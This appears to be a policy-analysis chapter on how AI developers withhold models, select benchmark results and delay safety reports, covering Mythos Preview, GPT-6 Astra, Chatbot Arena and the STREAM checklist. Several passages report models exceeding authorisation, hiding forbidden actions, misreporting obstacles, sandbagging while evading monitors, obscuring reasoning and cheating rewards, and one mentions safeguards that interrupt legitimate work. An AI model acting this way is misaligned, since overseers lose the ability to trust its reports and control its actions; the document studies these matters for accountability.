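
Developers can combine these options, for example by selling a model to everyone while reserving one of its abilities for a few users. They can also move from one option to another over time, which is called staged release.

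The right choice depends on where the danger comes from. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separates harm by malicious users from harm by a model that takes unauthorised actions on its own. Restricting access to trusted people reduces the danger from malicious users, but it does much less about a model that its developer can't control, because such a model can also do damage inside the company.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

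OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text. It released only a small version at first, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The AI blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but that the concern was reasonable at the time, since OpenAI didn't know what effect cheap machine-written text would have. Other researchers had published their own full-size version by August 2019, so OpenAI's caution delayed public access to such a model by about six months. GPT-2 is often cited as a false alarm, and it shows that a developer can overestimate a danger, though a cautious company also hopes its trial will end without harm.

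In March 2023, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 but published a technical report that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, but readers could not tell from the report how much each reason mattered. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to matter more later.

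Withholding a model is different from withholding information about it. Anyone with a subscription could test GPT-4 but could not learn how OpenAI had built it. A developer can also describe a model in detail while letting almost nobody use it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from release as too dangerous. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because both attackers and defenders can use this skill, Anthropic decided to give defenders a head start.

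Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

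Anthropic published a lot of information about Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public couldn't use. The system card ran to 244 pages and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling commercially. The company also published an account of how the model finds flaws and a separate assessment of the risk that it would act against its makers' intentions.

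Some of what Anthropic disclosed was unflattering. It admitted that its models had on rare occasions taken clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, had seemed to hide them. It had discovered oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate what its models can do. It concluded that Mythos Preview didn't dramatically speed up AI research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic also disclosed in the card that staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour.

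Outsiders could check part of the case for withholding the model, because the partners had access to it and software maintainers could see whether the reported flaws were real. Anthropic's claim that it had found thousands of zero-days was harder to verify quickly, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The partners also weren't neutral, since they got early access to a powerful tool, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to.

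A footnote in the system card states that Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require any of this restraint. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* argued that Anthropic had found a specific threat and limited the release for that reason, so the footnote did not prove that the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model. That is the more natural reading, and it counts in Anthropic's favour that it did more than its rules required. But because no rule had triggered the restriction, the public could not tell from the rules what would end it. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic's "eventual goal" of letting users safely deploy models of this class at scale, but that goal includes no date and no test that the safeguards must pass.

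On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. It also offered Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small vetted group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

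A short delay would be consistent with Anthropic using the time to fix software and build better safeguards, or with it wanting dramatic publicity before a product launch. To judge between these explanations, it would help to know how many of the reported flaws had been fixed by June and how well Fable 5's safeguards held up against outside attackers.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of dangerous ability in cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) dates this version of the framework to April 2025, more than a year before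 OpenAI applied the Critical label to a model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

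OpenAI based the rating on several kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the maintainers. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

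OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's capabilities. It gave a small group of testers access to advanced cybersecurity functions and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers got a version with stronger safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also relied on separate filters and account monitoring.

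OpenAI warned that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task run through the company's programming interface would stop.

The public learned a good deal about the danger but couldn't reproduce the main evidence for it. OpenAI's published exploit scores came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary customers who repeat the tests should expect lower scores. V8's maintainers could confirm the two new flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes evaluations of the model's behaviour by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, though such evaluators work on terms they negotiate with the developer.

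OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed some bad news. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI would probably have left that out if it had wanted only to reassure customers.

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated "Critical" once its safeguards are good enough. By late October, the company was selling another model with that rating, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections built for Astra and at half the price of the model it replaced. The definition of the danger is public, but OpenAI decides when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

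### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of concerns about the model's own conduct. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users.

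OpenAI withheld the whole model and disclosed far less about it than Anthropic had about Mythos Preview. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them.

The checks that OpenAI has described are internal. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

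OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the model is believable, partly because it was embarrassing. The company made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, when few companies would want to describe a planned flagship as more deceptive than the old one. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have withheld it too, particularly when it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

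OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing closely with Anthropic, which was days away from going public. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to have a new flagship model ready, although the timing doesn't show that it cut corners.

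The new model's test results leave some doubt about how firm OpenAI's standard for release was. In the "blocker deception" section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to tell whether the model had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

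### The debate over never releasing

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, raised the possibility that companies might permanently withhold their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

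Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests. The sources said that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people checking it.

One proposal was for the companies to keep their strongest models in-house and sell products that gave outsiders some of the models' capabilities for business, science and mathematics. Business Today, summarising the same account, adds that researchers also saw risks in internal testing and use.

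OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that releases might take longer because of safety requirements the company had recently introduced. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic also pointed to a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the debate was taking place.

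More than two dozen sources make it very likely that many insiders were worried. Their accounts are weaker evidence about the models, because Mills does not name the sources and provides no test transcripts or independent measurements. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen the behaviour and how many had heard about it from colleagues. Worried insiders are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

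Published evidence supports part of the account. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring in some tests. But much of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The sources described stronger models that did something similar without being told to, and nobody outside the companies can confirm that yet.

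In response to the report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Testimony would help, especially if the witnesses could bring test records.

### Telling a real danger from a convenient one

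Outsiders struggle to judge these decisions because a company can have several reasons for the same restriction. By limiting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept it from criminals, but it also made the model harder for competitors to distill, reserved a scarce product for important customers and signaled that it had built something extraordinary. A company with too few chips to serve everyone, or with a disappointing model, could also use safety as an excuse.

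An announcement that a model is too dangerous to release is therefore weak evidence by itself. Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be exaggerating for commercial reasons, and that a sincere company would make the announcement 90% of the time and an exaggerating one 60%. The announcement should raise their confidence in the company's sincerity only from 50% to 60%, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6). If the company instead provides something that a sincere company would offer 90% of the time and an exaggerating one only 10%, their confidence should rise to 90%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why stronger evidence comes from conduct that would be difficult or expensive for a company whose stated reason was false.

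Outside confirmation of the danger is the most useful evidence of this kind. A company can't easily fake a flaw in someone else's browser that the browser's maintainers then have to fix. By this standard, the evidence is fairly strong for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra and weak for GPT-6.1 Astra. Confirmation can't prove that safety was the company's main motive, but if independent testers agree that a model is dangerous, the public has much less need to know whether the company also hoped to profit from the delay.

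A condition for release also helps if the company states it in advance and others can measure it. Without such a condition, a company can announce that a model has become safe as soon as a competitor overtakes it. OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closest, since the company wrote it before having a model that met it, but it defines the danger much more precisely than the safeguards required for release. A better condition would name the tests, the required scores and who would run the tests.

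The third sign is lost revenue, which is hard to judge because it depends on what the company would have earned otherwise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's slower pace to the risks of GPT-6.1 Astra and to an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Delay is expensive in a close race, so the slower pace carries some weight. But OpenAI went on selling other models while it held Astra back, and Anthropic charged a high listed price for Mythos Preview while limiting who could buy it.

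Restraint can also improve a company's reputation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly diverging on whether to slow down as both prepared for expected stock listings. Investors might take "too dangerous to release" as a boast about the technology, or as a warning that the company won't be able to sell its best work. On the day of the Axios report in November, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time, in premarket trading. The report may not have caused the fall, but the timing gives no support to the idea that alarming news always helps an AI company.

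A sincere developer can become more credible by publishing more about the models it withholds. Some details, such as working exploits, have to stay secret. But OpenAI could name the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, and publish both the model's scores and the scores OpenAI wanted. That information would be of little use to an attacker, and it would let outsiders check whether the next model had reached the scores OpenAI wanted.

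## Test results that are selected, delayed or left out

Most released models come with dozens of test scores. But the developer chooses which version of the model to test, which tools to give it, how many times to run each test, and which results to publish and when. It can mislead people through these choices even if every number it publishes is true. A company usually wants its capability scores to look high and its danger scores to look low, so readers have different biases to watch for in each.

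### Publishing the best of many private versions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom, much as chess ratings do.

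In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025 to look for unreleased models that companies were testing under anonymous labels. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. A company could look at the scores, release the version it liked and leave the other scores unpublished.

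Publishing only the highest score gives a company an advantage even if all its versions are equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so it will be somewhat too high or too low by chance. If these errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. (The standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors.) With a standard deviation of 10 points, the company gains about 20 points without improving anything. The gain is about 6 points for the better of two versions, 15 for the best of ten and 22 for the best of 50, so most of the benefit comes from the first few tries.

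Noise of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069 with margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. A 17-point gap is therefore not unusual, but four other models ranked between the two copies. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

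The paper's estimates of the total advantage are less convincing. Its summary of findings puts the gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. Both figures come from simulations, but they can't describe the same situation, since testing more versions should never reduce the gain. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the same bell-curve calculation, that implies noise of about 5 points. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how noisy the scores are.

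LMArena also argued that the simulation mixed up two sources of the gain: luck and real differences between versions. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates the two and points out that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. If the 27 versions differ in true quality by about 10 points, on top of 10 points of noise, the winner will score about 28 points above the average version, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck.

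New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. If a model has a lucky gain of 20 points after 2,000 votes, that gain should shrink to 10 points by 4,000 votes and to 2 by 20,000. But journalists and customers are most interested in a model at launch. LMArena used to announce scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes cast before its release. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) labels such scores preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

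That policy deals with the lucky votes, but companies can still test several private versions, and LMArena shares those results only with them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that this hides useful evidence of how good companies are at building models. If 26 of a company's 27 attempts were mediocre, customers might reasonably doubt that its next model would be good.

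Private testing also gives companies questions from real users, which they can train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as the judge. That is a fair objection to the number, but training on a test's own questions probably helps at least somewhat.

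Neither side is neutral, because several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs the cooperation of the companies it ranks. The two sides also disagree about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratories doing so and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena said that it had published its policy in March 2024, that it was open to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

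Even a real advantage on the leaderboard helps customers only if they get the model that earned it. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because it seemed worse than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation from TechCrunch, that the version Meta entered was "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one users could get.

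### One model on two harnesses

A developer can also change a score without changing the model, by changing the harness, which is the software that passes the model each question, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show unusually clearly how much the harness matters. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and humans can solve all of them.

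When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 test, published results from two harnesses on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. The scores below are for different amounts of reasoning, which the tester can set.

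| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better on the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning turned off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% beside 7.8% for the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, with two settings changed, but didn't warn readers that Sol had used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison spread widely and that The Next Web had itself printed it without the caveat.

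OpenAI knew how much the two settings mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had reported that they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A fair comparison would still have been impressive, because Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, eight times Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI had a good argument for using its own harness. The official one discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old messages, so OpenAI's settings better reflect what its customers get. The Standard harness is better for ARC Prize's purpose, which is to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. Both scores are informative, but comparing a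 score from one harness with a score from the other was misleading. ARC Prize now plans to report both, with labels.

OpenAI also notes that its published scores are the highest it recorded at any effort setting. The setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, but on the Standard harness scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A customer who pays for less reasoning may therefore not get the advertised result on every task.

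OpenAI did publish some unfavourable comparisons. Its launch page for Astra shows the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad index of capabilities (61.2 to 65.7) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge (57.2% to 65.0%).

### Safety reports that arrived late or never

The more basic problem with safety tests is that companies sometimes haven't published any results by the time people can use a model. In the spring and summer of 2025, four large developers released prominent models without full safety documentation.

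Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. From early April, it said that a report was forthcoming (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The first, six-page model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

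Google explained the delay by saying that the model was still a preview. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the company will publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the models become generally available. Waiting makes sense when only a few testers can use a model, but anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company can postpone its safety report by calling a public product a preview, it can decide for itself when its promises apply.

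Dozens of British parliamentarians accused Google, in an open letter on 29 August 2025, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at the Seoul summit in 2024 and which call for public reporting on safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, later listed 63. In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

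Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It did not say when the institute had tested the model. Howays, a website summarising TIME's reporting, says Google gave the institute access only after the public release. Howays is a weak source, but if it is right, the late access was a worse failing than the late model card. An outside test that starts after release can't influence the decision to release, while a card published a month after release can still report tests that the company did in time.

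OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since a generally weaker model probably can't help an amateur make a biological weapon if o3 can't. But it doesn't cover safeguards. A weaker model can be easier to trick or more likely to give harmful advice, and a report on o3 doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 refuses dangerous requests.

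Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. Nolan describes the card as about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta let people download the model's weights, so researchers could test it more freely than Gemini. But Meta couldn't take the weights back if researchers found something dangerous, so it had more reason than Google to publish its safety results before releasing the model.

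xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about six weeks later. That is the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed. Google and OpenAI at least gave reasons that outsiders could argue with. Meta and xAI seem to have given none.

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a review by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately. Both figures also count every release equally, although a company may publish many small variants of one model and document only the most important. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies,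 but they skip reports too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

Google, OpenAI and xAI now routinely publish safety documents for their main models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for its 2026 releases, including Gemini 4 Argon. But readers can't tell from the page whether a card was on time, because it gives only the date the card was published or last updated. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed under 27 June 2025, and the page doesn't show the April card or the 22 days when the model had none.

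Google has also begun to publish separate reports assessing its models against its safety framework, including one for Gemini 3 Pro. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, Google disclosed that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, along with tests of abilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. OpenAI also published a system card for GPT-6 Astra. The main question for these companies' flagship models is now whether readers can verify what the documents contain.

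### What makes a safety result checkable

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 45% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, and concludes that the risk is low. The number may be accurate, but on its own it is almost useless for judging the risk.

Readers need something to compare a model's test score with. The same score could put a model well below specialists if they answer 80% of the questions, but above them if they answer 30%, which would make it better than the people whose help a terrorist might otherwise need. Companies differ a lot in what they provide. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) credited Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, including comparisons with humans and other AI models. It found none for DeepSeek's R1. A developer should also describe the people it compared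 the model with, since "better than the average human" means something different if the humans were biology students.

A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try very hard. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for example by writing better prompts, giving it tools or allowing several attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much elicitation can change a result. If a company tested a dangerous ability with a harness as limiting as the Standard one was for Astra, it could report 63% for a model that a determined user could get close to 100% from.

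A model's score depends on how many attempts it is allowed. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four. An attacker can usually try again, so the second figure is often closer to the real risk.

Safeguards can hide an ability too. A model that could correctly answer 80% of the questions about making a toxin, but refuses to answer half of them, scores 40%. Someone who finds a way around the refusals can still use its full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists reporting results only from models with safeguards in place as an example of selective disclosure. OpenAI avoided this problem in its main cybersecurity tests of Astra by running them without the protections that customers encounter.

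If a company doesn't set a threshold in advance, it can call a test result of 45% reassuring today and 60% reassuring for the next model. Most safety frameworks are too vague to prevent this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The study scored written commitments, so a company may be stricter in practice, but outsiders can't hold it to a standard it hasn't written down.

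The tested model may not be the one people use. Developers often test several versions during training, and later changes can weaken a safeguard or strengthen an ability. The same model can also behave differently in different products. OpenAI warns that it tests its GPT models in a research environment or through its programming interface, where the instructions and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT. xAI offers Grok 4.20 in single-agent and multi-agent modes, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

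### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues turned these concerns into STREAM, a standard for the documents that accompany a model. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 questions under six headings, though some questions are alternatives to each other. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, but McCaslin and colleagues say that much of it also applies to other dangers. STREAM measures only how well a company reports a test, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

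A prominent safety result for GPT-6 Astra shows how the checklist works. OpenAI built an evaluation in response to its models' break-in at another company. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The table compares STREAM's main questions with what OpenAI says about this result on the launch page. OpenAI refers readers to the longer system card for more findings, so details missing from the launch page may appear there.

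| STREAM heading | What it asks for | What OpenAI gives on the launch page |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger, an example task, and the results that would confirm or rule out concern | The danger, but no example or threshold |
| Test construction and scoring | Number and type of tasks, and how graders judged them | None of these |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and how testers prompted the model | Sol ran without production safeguards; unclear whether Astra did too |
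| Performance | Typical scores, number of runs, and margin of error | One percentage per model |
| Baseline | Human performance, or another comparison and the reason for it | Sol's score, but none for competitors' models |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, and any disagreement among reviewers | The conclusion that Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned model" |

The 0% is hard to interpret because the number of tasks is missing. By a standard 95% rule, a model that passes all of n independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a model that misbehaves one time in ten, while zero in 3,000 would put the rate below about one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, an agent that performs millions of tasks would fail thousands of times.

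Readers can sometimes work out part of what a developer leaves out. In another test, which measures whether a model tries to get around a safety check, OpenAI reported rates of 0.29% for Sol and 0.00% for Astra but did not publish the number of trials. If the rate is simply failures divided by trials, Sol had at least about 340 trials, since one failure in 340 is 0.29%. If Astra had the same number, its true rate is probably below 0.9%.

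The launch page's general note that scores are "the maximum at any effort" is also ambiguous for a test where lower is better. The maximum is the best result on a capability test, but here it should be the worst. The note doesn't make clear whether Astra scored 0% at every effort setting, which would be more reassuring, or whether OpenAI chose the setting with the fewest failures.

The fall from 48% for Sol to 0% for Astra is too large to be chance unless the test was tiny. It is harder to tell whether the improvement would carry over to situations unlike the test, particularly if OpenAI trained Astra on tasks like those in the test. STREAM's example tasks and alternative test conditions would help readers judge that.

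### Good reasons to leave something out

Publishing some of the information on the checklist could do harm. A sample question about making a virus more transmissible, together with a correct answer, might teach a reader the step the test was meant to guard. A detailed list of what a model does well could show malicious users the most promising line of attack. A developer has a stronger excuse for leaving these details out of its system card than for leaving out the margin of error.

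Secrecy also helps keep test questions out of later models' training data. ARC Prize measured Astra mainly on its Semi-Private games for this sort of reason, but it let anyone play a public set to see what the test involves.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer remove hazardous details from the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body then writes a short statement about what it saw, which the developer includes in the report. This works only if the body is competent and free to criticise, but it is much better than an unexplained gap. Several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), so for them the extra work would mostly be the public statement.

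Lack of time is a more ordinary excuse for late or incomplete reports. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that several teams often have to run and review the tests on a tight commercial schedule. Requiring the full report on launch day could make them rush the tests or write them up badly. A company could solve this by publishing a short document at release that gives the tests it has finished, the main results and the date of the full report. STREAM also asks how long reviewers had to interpret the results before deployment, which would show outsiders whether anyone had time to reconsider.

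Most of the information STREAM asks for would give almost no help to someone trying to make a weapon. This includes the number of questions, the margin of error, the model version, how often graders agreed and the threshold for concern. Biosecurity is usually a believable reason for a company to leave out a sample question, but a much weaker reason to leave out the number of questions as well.

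## Models used inside the company before or instead of release

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, but by then their staff may have used the model for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it.

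### Why the best models work inside first

A developer's staff can use a model as soon as its training ends. Public release takes longer because the developer has to finish its tests, add safeguards and find enough chips to serve millions of people. Daily use by staff also helps the company find faults.

Researchers also need versions of a model that the company would never sell. One is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Developers use it to measure what a model could do if somebody got around its refusals.

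The larger commercial reason to keep a model internal is that it might do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Stix and colleagues argue that a company with such models might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and would gain far more than it could by selling access. Each model would help build the next, so a small lead could grow as long as competitors didn't get the model too.

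Developers already use models to write code, generate and sort training data, run experiments and test other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

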